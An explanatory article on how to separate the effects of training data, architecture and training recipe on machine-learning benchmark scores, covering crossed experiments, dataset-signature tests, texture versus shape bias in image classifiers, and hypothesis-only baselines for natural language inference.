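# Separating dataset bias from model architecture in the measured behaviour of machine-learning systems

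## What a benchmark score depends on

A benchmark in machine learning is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers run a trained system on the items, report its score, usually as the percentage it gets right, and compare systems by these scores. When one system outscores another, the usual explanation is that it has a better design, but it may also have learned from better data, or from data that happened to resemble the test, or its engineers may have tuned it more carefully. The test may also reward a habit that has little to do with the skill it is named after.

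Telling these causes apart is a problem of experimental design, and it helps to write the score as a function of everything that goes into it:

score = f(architecture, training data, training recipe, seed, test data)

### The five terms

A network's architecture is the design fixed before training: its layers, connections and attention pattern, meaning which parts of the input each position can draw on. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, while a transformer lets each position weigh information from many others. Neither design contains knowledge of cows or grammar at the start, but each makes some rules easier to learn than others. This is an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well.

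Inductive biases affect which examples a network finds hard, even when the data stays the same. Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, trained variants of two convolutional designs, ResNet and VGG, on the same small photographs, 20 or more times each, and scored how hard every photograph was for every network. The scores for eight well-chosen photographs were enough to tell which design had produced them. An image's difficulty therefore depends on the design, the other images in the training set and, to some extent, the training run.

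The training data is the set of examples used to adjust the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The training recipe covers the choices other than architecture and dataset: the objective that training optimises, the augmentation (such as random crops and colour changes), the schedule, and hyperparameters such as the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. The test data is the set of items used to compute the score.

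How much does each term matter? Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, gives a rough idea of the sizes from 64 language models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. Start with data. The chip company Nvidia had reported that models of the same size, given the same amount of text, scored 3 points higher after training on its own web collection than on one rival collection, and 7 points higher than on another. Then recipe: Allen-Zhu tuned the learning rate of a standard 8-billion-parameter transformer and beat Nvidia's transformer by 2.5 points on the same ten tests, with the same data and budget. The change of architecture under study, a set of light connections between neighbouring words, added 0.8 to 1.5 points on a slightly larger set of tests. So a careless baseline could have hidden the architectural gain, or faked one twice the size. (In an earlier comparison on about a tenth of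 the text, the gain was mostly smaller than the variation between seeds.)

The choice of test can reverse a ranking. One of Allen-Zhu's 8-billion-parameter models replaces attention with a running memory of fixed size. It scored 68.0 to the standard transformer's 66.9 on the average of thirteen knowledge and commonsense tests, but 61.3 to the transformer's 64.7 on twelve measures that include reading-comprehension tests.

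### Bias in the training data and bias in the test data

Dataset bias is a regularity in training or test data that comes from how people collected the data rather than from the task it represents. For example, a collection of animal photographs may show cows mostly on grass and camels mostly on sand because that is where people photograph them, although the task of recognising animals does not require those backgrounds. A network can use the regularity as a shortcut, a rule that scores well on a dataset without doing the task the dataset is meant to test.

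Dataset bias affects both what a network learns and how well it scores. If cows and grass nearly always appear together in the training photographs, the rule "grass means cow" fits almost as well as a rule about the animal, and the network's inductive bias helps determine which one it learns. A network that learned the grass rule keeps its high score as long as the test photographs come from the same kind of places, and loses it when they do not. A network that learned to recognise the animal can also score well on a biased test, so the total score does not show which rule a network learned. Testing on held-out photographs that the network has never seen does not solve this by itself, because they usually come from the same collection as the training data.

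In an early study of dataset bias, *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), Torralba and Efros trained one standard method for finding cars in photographs separately on six well-known datasets and tested each classifier on all six. Average precision, a score that rewards ranking the true cars first, was 53.4% when the training and test images came from the same dataset and 27.5% when they came from different ones. For Caltech-101, a set of tidy single-object pictures, it fell from 96.9% to 26.7%. Because the method stayed the same, the fall comes from the data, but the experiment does not show how much is due to limited training sets and how much to test sets that define the task differently. Torralba and Efros suspected four causes acting together: collectors select certain kinds of picture, photographers frame objects in habitual ways, labellers disagree about what a category covers, and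 datasets differ in the non-car images they include. A classifier trained on few kinds of non-car becomes overconfident.

### Why one score cannot identify its cause

A test might contain 1,000 photographs, half of cows and half of camels, with the background typical of the animal shown in 800 and typical of the other animal in 200. A model that classifies by background alone gets the 800 right and the 200 wrong, so it scores 80%. A model that ignores the background and identifies the animal correctly 80% of the time in either setting gets 640 of the 800 and 160 of the 200 right, so it also scores 80%.

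Now balance the test, so that the background agrees with the animal in only 500 of the 1,000 photographs.

| | Cue agrees in 80% of images | Cue agrees in 50% of images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model that reads only the background | 80% | 50% |
| Model that recognises the animal 80% of the time | 80% | 80% |

Real networks probably fall somewhere between these two. Suppose a model follows the background on a share *p* of the images and recognises the animal with accuracy *q* on the rest. It scores 0.8*p* + *q*(1 − *p*) on the biased test and 0.5*p* + *q*(1 − *p*) on the balanced test. One score alone can't determine *p* and *q*, because many pairs of values fit it, but subtracting the balanced score from the biased score leaves 0.3*p*. If a model scores 80% on the biased test and 65% on the balanced test, the difference is 0.15, so it follows the background on half the images and recognises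 the animal with 80% accuracy on the rest. This calculation assumes that the model is such a mixture and that the balanced test balances the background rather than some other feature, such as the time of day.

The same difficulty appears in the theory of educational and psychological testing. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, notes that many different causal structures can produce the same observed answers. It gives the example of a coding benchmark with items taken from a popular tutorial website. The rankings are stable across runs and pass every internal check, but the top models are the ones that had the website in their training data, and their scores reflect memorization. Adding more test items would only measure that memorization more precisely.

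A balanced test can show that a model relies on the background, but not why. The training photographs may have been unbalanced, or the architecture may pick up the texture of grass more readily than the outline of a cow. Telling these explanations apart requires training more networks.

### A crossed experiment, worked through

In a crossed experiment, researchers train every architecture on every dataset so that they can estimate the effects of architecture and dataset separately. The smallest version has two architectures and two datasets, which gives four networks. The invented numbers below are the four networks' scores on the same test.

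| | Biased training data | Balanced training data | Effect of data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Architecture A | 90 | 85 | 5 |
| Architecture B | 88 | 70 | 18 |
| Effect of architecture | 2 | 15 | |

Architecture A beats B by 2 points after training on biased data and by 15 after training on balanced data, so the average effect of architecture is (2 + 15) / 2 = 8.5 points. Biased data raises A's score by 5 points and B's by 18, so the average effect of data is (5 + 18) / 2 = 11.5 points. These gains suggest that the test shares the bias. On a balanced test, biased data might well lower scores, so these effects depend on the test as much as on the networks. The interaction is how much the effect of architecture changes when the data changes, 15 − 2 = 13 points, which equals the change in the effect of data between architectures, 18 − 5 = 13.

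The score rises 20 points from the worst cell (B with balanced data, 70) to the best (A with biased data, 90), but the share due to data depends on which factor is changed first. If the architecture is changed first, it adds 15 points and the data adds 5. If the data is changed first, it adds 18 points and the architecture adds 2. The data's share is therefore 25% in one order and 90% in the other, and there is no reason to prefer either order. Although the two averages add up to 20, that does not justify reporting that data accounts for 11.5 of those points.

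The average of 11.5 is a compromise between the routes and describes neither architecture. It also depends on which architectures are included. Adding two more that behave exactly like A lowers the average effect of data to 8.25, though no network has changed its behaviour. If the interaction were zero, the data would have the same effect on every architecture, and "how much is due to the data" would have one answer. When the interaction is larger than either average effect, the question has to specify an architecture, and an honest report has to give all four cells.

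Talkhan, Abdelbaky and Omara (2026), in *Representation and Model Contributions on Small Molecular Benchmarks*, turn this into a working rule. They predicted properties of molecules and crossed models with representations, the lists of features that describe each molecule to the model. A representation isn't quite a dataset, but the same arithmetic applies. They call the representation the larger influence, whatever the order, only when its average effect exceeds the model's by more than the size of the interaction. The invented example fails this test, since 11.5 exceeds 8.5 by only 3 and the interaction is 13. One of their real comparisons, on how readily molecules dissolve in fat, narrowly passes, since the representation led by 0.157 units of prediction error and the interaction was 0.153.

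Interactions can be small. In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) tested five published improvements to a small language model in 16 combinations, running each twice, and found that the gains mostly added up. Conventions for reporting interactions vary. Sengupta, like many statisticians, reports half the difference between the two effects, so the 13 above would appear as 6.5.

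In image recognition the interaction can be far bigger. Huang (2026), in *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, trained three architectures on three standard image datasets, 50 times for each pairing. The mean test accuracies, in percent, were these:

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 (convolutional) | 94.68 | 77.04 | 65.42 |
| ViT-Tiny (transformer) | 93.68 | 70.06 | 55.55 |
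| ConvNeXt-Tiny (newer convolutional) | 96.61 | 79.34 | 67.82 |

ResNet-18 leads the small transformer by 1.0 point on CIFAR-10 and by 9.9 on Tiny-ImageNet. Someone who tested only on CIFAR-10 would conclude that the choice between them hardly matters. The 8.9-point difference between the two leads mixes the interaction of architecture and data with other effects. Huang warns that the transformer also had a different training recipe, with longer training, a different optimiser and heavier augmentation. The test set changes along with the training set, from ten classes to two hundred, and CIFAR-10 scores are so close to the maximum that no model can lead by much.

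### Do real datasets carry signatures?

The biased cue in the cow and camel example was known in advance, but nobody has labelled such cues in real datasets, and large modern collections may not contain any. Torralba and Efros devised a test for this called "Name That Dataset". They mixed images from several datasets, trained a classifier to name the dataset each image came from, and checked whether it beat chance on new images. It could not do so if all the datasets were fair samples of the same visual world.

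In 2011, Torralba and Efros trained a simple linear classifier to identify which of twelve datasets an image came from. With 1,000 training images from each dataset, it was right 39% of the time, where guessing gives 8%. Since this could be because some datasets held street scenes and others single objects, they repeated the test using only cars cropped from five of the datasets. Accuracy was 61%, where guessing gives 20%. The cars themselves differed between datasets, with a high proportion of side views in one and of racing cars in another.

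Later collections were thousands of times larger and came from all over the web, partly in the hope of removing this bias. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test on YFCC, which comes from the photo site Flickr, and on CC and DataComp, both gathered from the wider web. A modern convolutional network correctly identified the source dataset for 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

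Architecture made little difference here. Five designs, from the AlexNet of 2012 onwards, scored between 77.8% and 84.7%, and a network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. As a control, Liu and He split one dataset at random into three pretend datasets. Networks could memorise small training sets of this kind but did no better than chance on new images, so the real datasets do differ in ways that networks can learn. Liu and He also blurred the images, added noise and shifted the colours. Accuracy mostly stayed above 75%, and they concluded that the networks were using more than technical traces such as file compression.

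Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, dispute that conclusion. The three collections hold images of different sizes, and a network needs all its inputs at one size. Resizing an image leaves faint marks that depend on its original size, and blur or colour shifts don't reliably remove them. To test whether networks use these marks, Saleknia and Sabokrou gave meaningless computer-generated textures to three networks trained to identify which dataset an image came from. Of 1,000 textures made at 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, each network assigned between 746 and 831 to DataComp. When the researchers shrank every photograph to one small size before enlarging it again, which weakens the marks, accuracy fell from about 85% to about 70%.

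Their most striking result is harder to interpret. They shrank each photograph, restored it to its original size and kept only the difference between the two versions, reasoning that this isolates the marks of resizing. Networks trained on these residues scored 88% to 89%, higher than those trained on the photographs themselves. But shrinking a picture removes fine detail, including edges that show what is in it, so the residues still contain some of the picture's content.

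The texture experiment also doesn't show how much the networks rely on size when they are given a real scene. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) had used a model to caption each image, then trained a text classifier on the captions alone. It identified the source dataset 64% of the time with short captions and 66% with long ones. A classifier given only the outlines of objects reached 73%. A caption can hardly preserve traces of resizing, so the datasets must also differ in subject matter.

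Saleknia and Sabokrou put the share of subject matter lower. They sorted the images into three groups by visual similarity, without using dataset labels, and the groups matched the datasets only 47% of the time. That figure probably underestimates the difference in content, because the three most natural groups of pictures need not separate Flickr from the rest of the web, even where their content differs. Saleknia and Sabokrou accept that there is some difference. Among the images that landed in the right group, CC leaned towards people and interiors, DataComp towards products and logos, and YFCC towards scenery and streets.

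Large datasets therefore do carry signatures, which come partly from subject matter and partly from how the files were processed. We cannot tell how much of the 84.7% comes from each, which is the same problem as with the 80% in the cow and camel test. A signature becomes a shortcut only when it lines up with the answers. For example, if an animal test took its cows from one website and its camels from another, and the two sites used different image sizes, a model could identify the animal from image size alone.

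### Four ways of separating the causes

Researchers work on the problem with four methods, often in combination.

- They change the architecture and hold the data fixed, as in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025), which compares three language-model designs after training on the same web text, with six seeds of each.
- They change the data and hold the architecture fixed, or, where retraining costs too much, settle for a matched comparison, which takes existing models that differ in one recorded factor and agree on the others.
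- They remove part of the input and score what is left: a model that gets only part of each item is a partial-input baseline, and its score on a visual benchmark with the images removed is a blind score.
- They measure inside the network, typically with a probe, a small classifier trained on the hidden activations to test whether they carry some piece of information, and compare the result with an untrained network, whose random weights show what the architecture produces before it has seen any data.

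## Texture and shape in image classifiers

Researchers have used all four methods to study whether image classifiers recognise objects by texture or by shape. Texture means a pattern that repeats across a surface, such as fur or scales, and shape means the contours of an object and its parts. As with cows and grass, the two cues point to the same answer in most ordinary photographs.

Most of the experiments use ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, and ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network often used as a reference.

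### The cue-conflict test

Earlier evidence was mixed. Convolutional networks did badly on sketches, which have shape but no texture, but the difference between sketches and the training photographs could alone explain the failure. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, avoided this problem by using images in which shape and texture indicate different categories. They combined 160 photographs of objects and 48 images of textures from 16 everyday categories by style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. One of the resulting images has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant.

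A network's shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

If a network's answer matches the shape in 30 of 100 pictures, the texture in 50 and neither in 20, its shape bias is 30/80, or 37.5%, because the measure excludes answers that match neither.

Ten people, who saw each picture for a fraction of a second, had a shape bias of 95.9%. The four networks had shape biases of 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16).

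All four networks are convolutional and had learned from the same photographs, so either convolution, with its small filters, or the training data could explain their texture bias. To separate the two explanations, Geirhos and colleagues kept ResNet-50 and changed the data. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the category. After training on this Stylized-ImageNet, ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 81%. They concluded that the texture bias was "not by design but induced by ImageNet training data".

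People often misremember the study as showing that texture bias comes from the architecture. For example, Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) cite it in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* for the texture bias of CNNs, which they call "inherent to their convolutional architecture".

The experiment does not fully rule out that view. It shows that ResNet-50 can learn shape when texture is useless, but it does not show which cue the network's inductive bias favours when both fit the data, as they do in ordinary photographs.

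The same study also contains a crossed experiment. BagNet-9 is a version of ResNet-50 that can use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, so it cannot relate distant parts of an object. The table gives the percentage of ordinary ImageNet test photographs for which the network's five best guesses included the right category.

| | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on Stylized-ImageNet | Effect of data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
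| ResNet-50 | 92.9 | 82.6 | 10.3 |
| BagNet-9 | 70.0 | 10.9 | 59.1 |
| Effect of architecture | 22.9 | 71.7 | |

The interaction between architecture and data is 48.8 points, larger than the average effect of architecture (47.3) or data (34.7). A network can reach 70% accuracy on ImageNet using only tiny image patches, so local detail is often enough to classify these images. When local detail in the training images is no longer useful for classification, architecture affects accuracy much more.

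### Locating the cause in training

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested the preference more directly by training AlexNet and ResNet-50 networks from scratch on ambiguous pictures. The right answer was the shape in some runs and the texture in others. If convolution favoured texture, the texture task should have been easier to learn.

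The clearest evidence that the networks could learn shape as easily as texture comes from Navon figures, which are large letters built out of many copies of a small letter. The large letter is the "shape" and the small letter is the "texture". Both come from the same alphabet, and a perfect score is possible on either task. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet needed less data and less training to learn the large letter. The style-transfer pictures are weaker evidence because their textures are hard to recognise. When Hermann and colleagues reanalysed the 2018 data, they found that people told to name the texture were right only 14.2% of the time, where guessing gives 6.25%.

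BagNet-17, which is limited to patches of 17 by 17 pixels, learned texture better than shape on both the Navon figures and the style-transfer pictures. An architecture can therefore impose a texture bias, though the two ordinary designs did not.

Random cropping during ImageNet training may be one cause of texture bias. The standard procedure trains networks on random crops that cover 8% to 100% of a photograph, each resized to fill the frame. A small crop of a cat may show its fur but not its outline. ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 28.4% after training on centre crops and 19.5% after training on random crops. Random cropping also lowered the shape bias of three other networks, by between 4.6 and 9.3 points.

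Augmentation such as cropping is part of the training recipe, but it also changes the images the network receives, much as if the photographers had stood closer. Hermann and colleagues treat it as a change to the data. They did not collect different photographs, so when they call the statistics of the training data the most important factor, they mean statistics changed by augmentation.

They then added augmentations that disturb texture and colour. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it.

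| ResNet-50 training | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard, with random crops | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| + augmentation applied more often | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| + three times as much training | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The final network classified images by shape most of the time, although it was not trained on any stylised images. Achieving this lowered ImageNet accuracy by 5.5 points, with nearly all of the loss in the last three steps. Colour distortion and blur did not lower accuracy.

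Architecture and training objective had smaller but not negligible effects. Across three objectives, AlexNet's shape bias exceeded ResNet-50's by 7.9 to 15.5 points, about as much as the choice of cropping changed shape bias. Convolution itself doesn't seem to explain such differences. Hermann and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 with local attention in place of its convolutions, and its shape bias was 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for the ordinary version. Training ResNet-50 to predict how far an image had been rotated raised its shape bias from 21.9% to 32.3%. SimCLR, which learns to match differently altered copies of the same image, reached 37.0%. But ordinary classification training with SimCLR's augmentations reached 40.4%, so SimCLR's gain probably came from the augmentations.

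Later work on CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, suggests a larger role for the training objective. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) reports that CLIP models lose some of their shape bias after further training on ImageNet with the usual classification objective, whether the image network is convolutional or a transformer. They keep it when the further training uses the same photographs but a contrastive objective, the kind CLIP was originally trained with. The effect of architecture may also depend on the training. In *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023), transformers were more shape-biased than modern convolutional networks after ordinary supervised training, but the difference was marginal after CLIP training.

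A network with a low shape bias can still encode shape. Hermann and colleagues trained probes on the hidden activations of ImageNet networks as they processed the ambiguous pictures. Probes on the last convolutional stage identified the shape 77.9% of the time in AlexNet and 66.2% in ResNet-50, compared with 6.25% by chance. Accuracy fell in later layers, so some of the bias arises late, as the network turns its features into a classification.

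### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the cue-conflict test exaggerates the role of texture. Style transfer carries over colours and pieces of contour along with the texture, and it covers the background as well as the object, so more of the image supports the texture category. Participants in the 2018 study answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues also point out that a network might choose the more conspicuous cue when two conflict, yet still perform well without it.

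They therefore removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. The test set had 800 ImageNet photographs in 16 categories, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. To remove texture, they applied a filter that smooths surfaces and keeps edges. To remove local shape, meaning the contours of an object's parts, they cut each image into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffled the pieces. A coarser 3 by 3 shuffle disrupted the overall outline, and converting the images to greyscale removed colour.

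A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without texture and 28% without local shape. The same architecture trained with a modern recipe, which uses heavier augmentation and a longer schedule, kept 62% without local shape. Twenty human participants kept 76% without local shape.

The 28% figure rules out the idea that the network only tallies textures. Each piece of the grid is about 37 pixels wide and keeps its texture, so shuffling the pieces would have had little effect on such a network.

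It is harder to conclude that the network depends more on local shape than on texture, because the two treatments differ in strength. By the researchers' measures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture in an image, while the shuffling left about 18% of the shape. A stronger filter would presumably have reduced accuracy more. Texture also matters more when categories are finely divided. When Burgert and colleagues repeated the test across all 1,000 ImageNet categories, which include many breeds of dog, average accuracy fell to 62% of its normal level with texture reduced and to 24% with local shape reduced.

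Shuffling also creates a grid of artificial edges across the image. As a control, the researchers copied only these edges onto intact photographs. With an 8 by 8 grid, the edges alone cut the standard ResNet-50's accuracy to 54%, while the full shuffle cut it to 7%. The researchers rightly conclude that the edges do not explain the whole effect, but the edges may account for a good part of it. They did not run this control for the 6 by 6 grid used in the main experiment.

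The comparison with people avoids the problem of unequal strength, since people and networks saw the same altered images, but it is flawed because their answers were counted differently. A network's answer counted only if the network gave it a probability above 50%, while people picked a category or pressed a "not clear" button. Under the usual rule, which takes the network's most probable answer, the standard ResNet-50 kept 36% without local shape and the modern one 67%. ConvNeXtV2, a recent convolutional design, kept 75%, about the same as people.

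Evidence from unaltered photographs again suggests that classifiers rely on texture. *Err on the Side of Texture* (Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel, 2024) compared photographs containing the texture most typical of their category with photographs containing some other texture, and found differences in accuracy of up to 66%. However, it identified the texture in each photograph from the classifier's own output, by checking which kind of texture image produces similar predictions. If a network mistakes a lizard for a honeycomb, this method will tend to label the photograph with a honeycomb texture, so the method itself creates some link between atypical textures and wrong answers. Human judges choosing among four textures agreed with the labels 61% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

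Burgert and colleagues also held the architecture fixed and changed the kind of image. They trained ResNet-50 on five collections each of everyday photographs, medical images and remote-sensing images.

- On everyday photographs, accuracy suffered most from the loss of local shape.
- On medical images it depended heavily on colour, except for chest X-rays, which have none. The effect of removing texture varied between the medical collections.
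- On remote-sensing images, where fields and housing estates look like repeating patterns, removing texture did much more damage than in the other two domains, and colour also mattered.

These differences cannot come from the architecture, but some come from pretraining. Most of the networks for everyday photographs had started from ImageNet weights, while the others started from scratch. When the remote-sensing networks also started from ImageNet weights, they lost up to 20% less accuracy on images without texture or colour, but the broad pattern stayed the same.

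### Is the reliance on local shape architectural?

Burgert and colleagues write that older networks' heavy reliance on local shape is "not architectural in nature". Their best evidence is the rise from 28% to 62% within ResNet-50. But several other networks with elaborate training recipes still relied heavily on local shape. The table gives the accuracy each network kept without local shape, and whether its listed recipe includes CutMix, an augmentation that pastes a rectangle from one training image into another.

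| | Accuracy kept | CutMix in the recipe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MobileNetV3 | 22% | no |
| EfficientNet | 24% | no |
| ResNet-50, standard | 28% | no |
| EfficientNetV2 | 42% | no |
| ConvMixer | 44% | yes |
| ConvNeXt | 61% | yes |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 62% | yes |
| ViT (transformer) | 64% | yes |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 65% | yes |
| Swin (transformer) | 71% | yes |
| DeiT (transformer) | 73% | yes |

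The study lists the same training recipe for MobileNetV3 and EfficientNetV2, including the learning rate, but they still differ by 20 points. The recipe as listed therefore cannot explain the difference. It may come from size rather than from the arrangement of layers, since MobileNetV3 has 5.4 million parameters and EfficientNetV2 has 24 million.

The last column suggests that the training recipe matters too. No network trained without CutMix kept more than 42%, while six of the seven trained with it kept at least 61%. CutMix trains a network to handle rectangular pieces and false edges, which the shuffling also produces. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that augmentations of this kind resemble their test. Some of the improvement in the modern ResNet-50 may therefore come from training on similarly cut-up images rather than from better use of shape.

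This pattern is only suggestive, because the networks differ in many other ways and the researchers had to piece together the training recipes from papers, code and model descriptions. They acknowledge that architecture or capacity may still play a role, and conclude that nobody has yet systematically separated the contributions of architecture and training. Training can clearly reduce the effect in ResNet-50, but this does not show that the effect is independent of architecture in general.

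### REFINED-BIAS

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticise the cue-conflict test on different grounds and propose a replacement called REFINED-BIAS.

The first criticism is that many of the cue-conflict pictures are unrecognisable. In an online survey, people correctly named the shape in these pictures 78% of the time and the texture only 42%. In one picture, elephant skin almost completely obscures a keyboard, so a network's failure to answer "keyboard" does not show that it prefers texture.

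Shape bias is also a ratio, so it doesn't show how often a network recognises the shape or the texture at all. A network that gets the shape right in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, the same as a network that gets the shape right in 80% and the texture in 20%. The ratio can rise simply because the network has become much worse at recognising texture.

The third problem is the restricted set of labels. An ImageNet network ranks 1,000 categories, but the test uses only 16. If "rabbit", which is not one of the 16, ranks first and "cat" ranks second, the test records "cat". Across the convolutional networks that Kim and colleagues examined, the top answer matched the shape in 4% of pictures with all labels allowed and in 20% with the restricted set. The ratio often changes much less. For ResNet-50, it is 19% with all labels and 22% with the restricted set.

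REFINED-BIAS shows the cues separately. It has 6,000 images in 20 categories, ten that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries. The shape images are white contours on black, and the texture images are rearranged patches from inside the object. People identified 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures. A network's score for each cue depends on how high the right category ranks among all its labels:

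sensitivity = average of 1 / (rank of the right category)

A right answer scores 1 if the network ranks it first, 1/2 if second and 1/100 if hundredth, so a network can score high on both texture and shape or low on both.

The new test also has weaknesses. White contours on black are as unlike ordinary photographs as the sketches that Geirhos and colleagues had avoided, although networks recognise the contours fairly well. The shapes and textures come from different objects, so a network's balance between the two depends on which categories the researchers choose. When Kim and colleagues used categories with less distinctive shapes and textures, most of the expected effects of training disappeared. They also validated the test partly by checking that training methods meant to encourage the use of shape raised the shape score, which assumes that those methods work. The cue-suppression measure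 of Burgert and colleagues failed the same check.

### Which conclusions hold under other measures

Kim and colleagues ran both tests on many of the same networks, so readers can see which older conclusions depend on the cue-conflict pictures.

| | Cue-conflict shape bias | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, standard | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet plus Stylized-ImageNet | 37% | 0.73 | 0.51 |
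| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 21% | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| ResNet-50, strong adversarial training | 74% | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| AlexNet, standard | 26% | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| InceptionV3, standard | 50% | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| BagNet-9, standard | 7% | 0.05 | 0.72 |

*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reproduced the 2018 finding that networks choose texture over shape when the two cues conflict, using standard image networks and a new set of conflicting pictures. The 2018 finding no longer supports the stronger claim that such networks make little use of shape, since the standard ResNet-50 is about equally sensitive to both cues. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) shows that in models that combine vision and language, rewording the prompt can shift the answers towards shape or texture while the network stays the same.

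There is good evidence that training data can change the bias of a fixed architecture. Adding stylised images to the training data raised ResNet-50's shape sensitivity from 0.56 to 0.73, measured on contour images that don't involve style transfer. The gap between people and standard networks also appears when cues are suppressed, although good training closes most of it.

Hermann and colleagues' conclusion that augmentation has a large effect still holds. AugMix and PRIME, two methods that distort the training images, raised ResNet-50's shape sensitivity to 0.73 and 0.80. Neither of the later studies varied cropping on its own, so the cropping result still rests on the cue-conflict pictures.

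There is no general trade-off between shape sensitivity and accuracy. The modern training recipe raised ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 80.1% and made it more sensitive to both shape and texture. The cue-conflict ratio stayed near 20% and did not reflect this gain in sensitivity. Adversarial training, which uses images with small changes designed to cause mistakes, raised the ratio to 74% even though sensitivity to both cues fell.

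Kim and colleagues' results most undermine the conclusion that architecture has only a small effect. The convolutional networks they compared were all trained on ImageNet with random crops as the only augmentation, yet their shape sensitivity ranged from 0.05 for BagNet-9 to 0.69 for InceptionV3. Without the BagNets, which are designed to use only small image patches, the lowest score was 0.36, for AlexNet. Hermann and colleagues had found AlexNet more shape-biased than ResNet-50, but ResNet-50 scored higher on the new test.

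The differences correlate with the size of the receptive field, the area of the image that can influence a single unit in the network's final layers. Across the convolutional designs, those with larger receptive fields were more sensitive to shape (rank correlation 0.94) and less sensitive to texture (−0.91). Kim and colleagues call this an architecture-dependent trade-off but caution that the correlation does not prove causation, since the designs also differ in depth and size.

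Sawada and colleagues made a more direct, though not perfectly controlled, comparison between two ImageNet-trained versions of ResNeXt-50, a relative of ResNet-50. One version had its filters spread out to cover a wider area. They froze both networks and trained only a new final layer for each task. The wider filters raised accuracy from 54.5% to 57.6% on sketches and from 92.9% to 95.0% on silhouettes. On dog breeds, which often share an outline and differ in their coats, accuracy fell from 71.5% to 45.0%.

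## Sentence inference and multiple-choice tests answered from part of the question

In many language tests, each item comes in separate parts, so researchers can withhold one part completely. This is cleaner than smoothing a photograph to remove its texture, which leaves some texture behind and may damage the shape. Much of the work on these partial-input baselines concerns natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

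Each item has a premise, a hypothesis and one of three labels. Take the premise "Two dogs are running through a field":

- "There are animals outdoors" must be true, so the label is entailment.
- "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" may or may not be true, so the label is neutral.
- "The pets are sitting on a couch" cannot be true, so the label is contradiction.

The label describes how the two sentences relate, so neither sentence alone should reveal it. The two best-known datasets are SNLI, with about 550,000 pairs based on photo captions, and MultiNLI, with about 425,000 pairs from fiction, letters, telephone calls and other sources. For both, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label.

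### How annotators gave the labels away

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Using only single words and pairs of neighbouring words, it chose the right label for 67.0% of SNLI and 53.9% of MultiNLI. Always choosing the most common label gives 34.3% and 35.4%. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, reached 69.0% and 55.5% with a neural network that processes the words in order. The two designs are very different, but their scores are within two points of each other on each dataset, which suggests that the signal lies in the data and can be found without a special architecture.

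The signal comes from the workers' writing habits. To write an entailment, they often made the premise vaguer, turning a dog into an animal or an exact number into "some". To write a neutral sentence, they added a purpose or an adjective. To write a contradiction, they used a negation or said the person in the photograph was asleep, which rules out most activities. "Cat" became a sign of contradiction, probably because many photographs show dogs. The example about the two dogs comes from the instructions given to the workers and may have taught them some of these habits.

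Poliak and colleagues measured how strongly a word gives away a label:

p(label | word) = occurrences of the word with that label / all occurrences of the word

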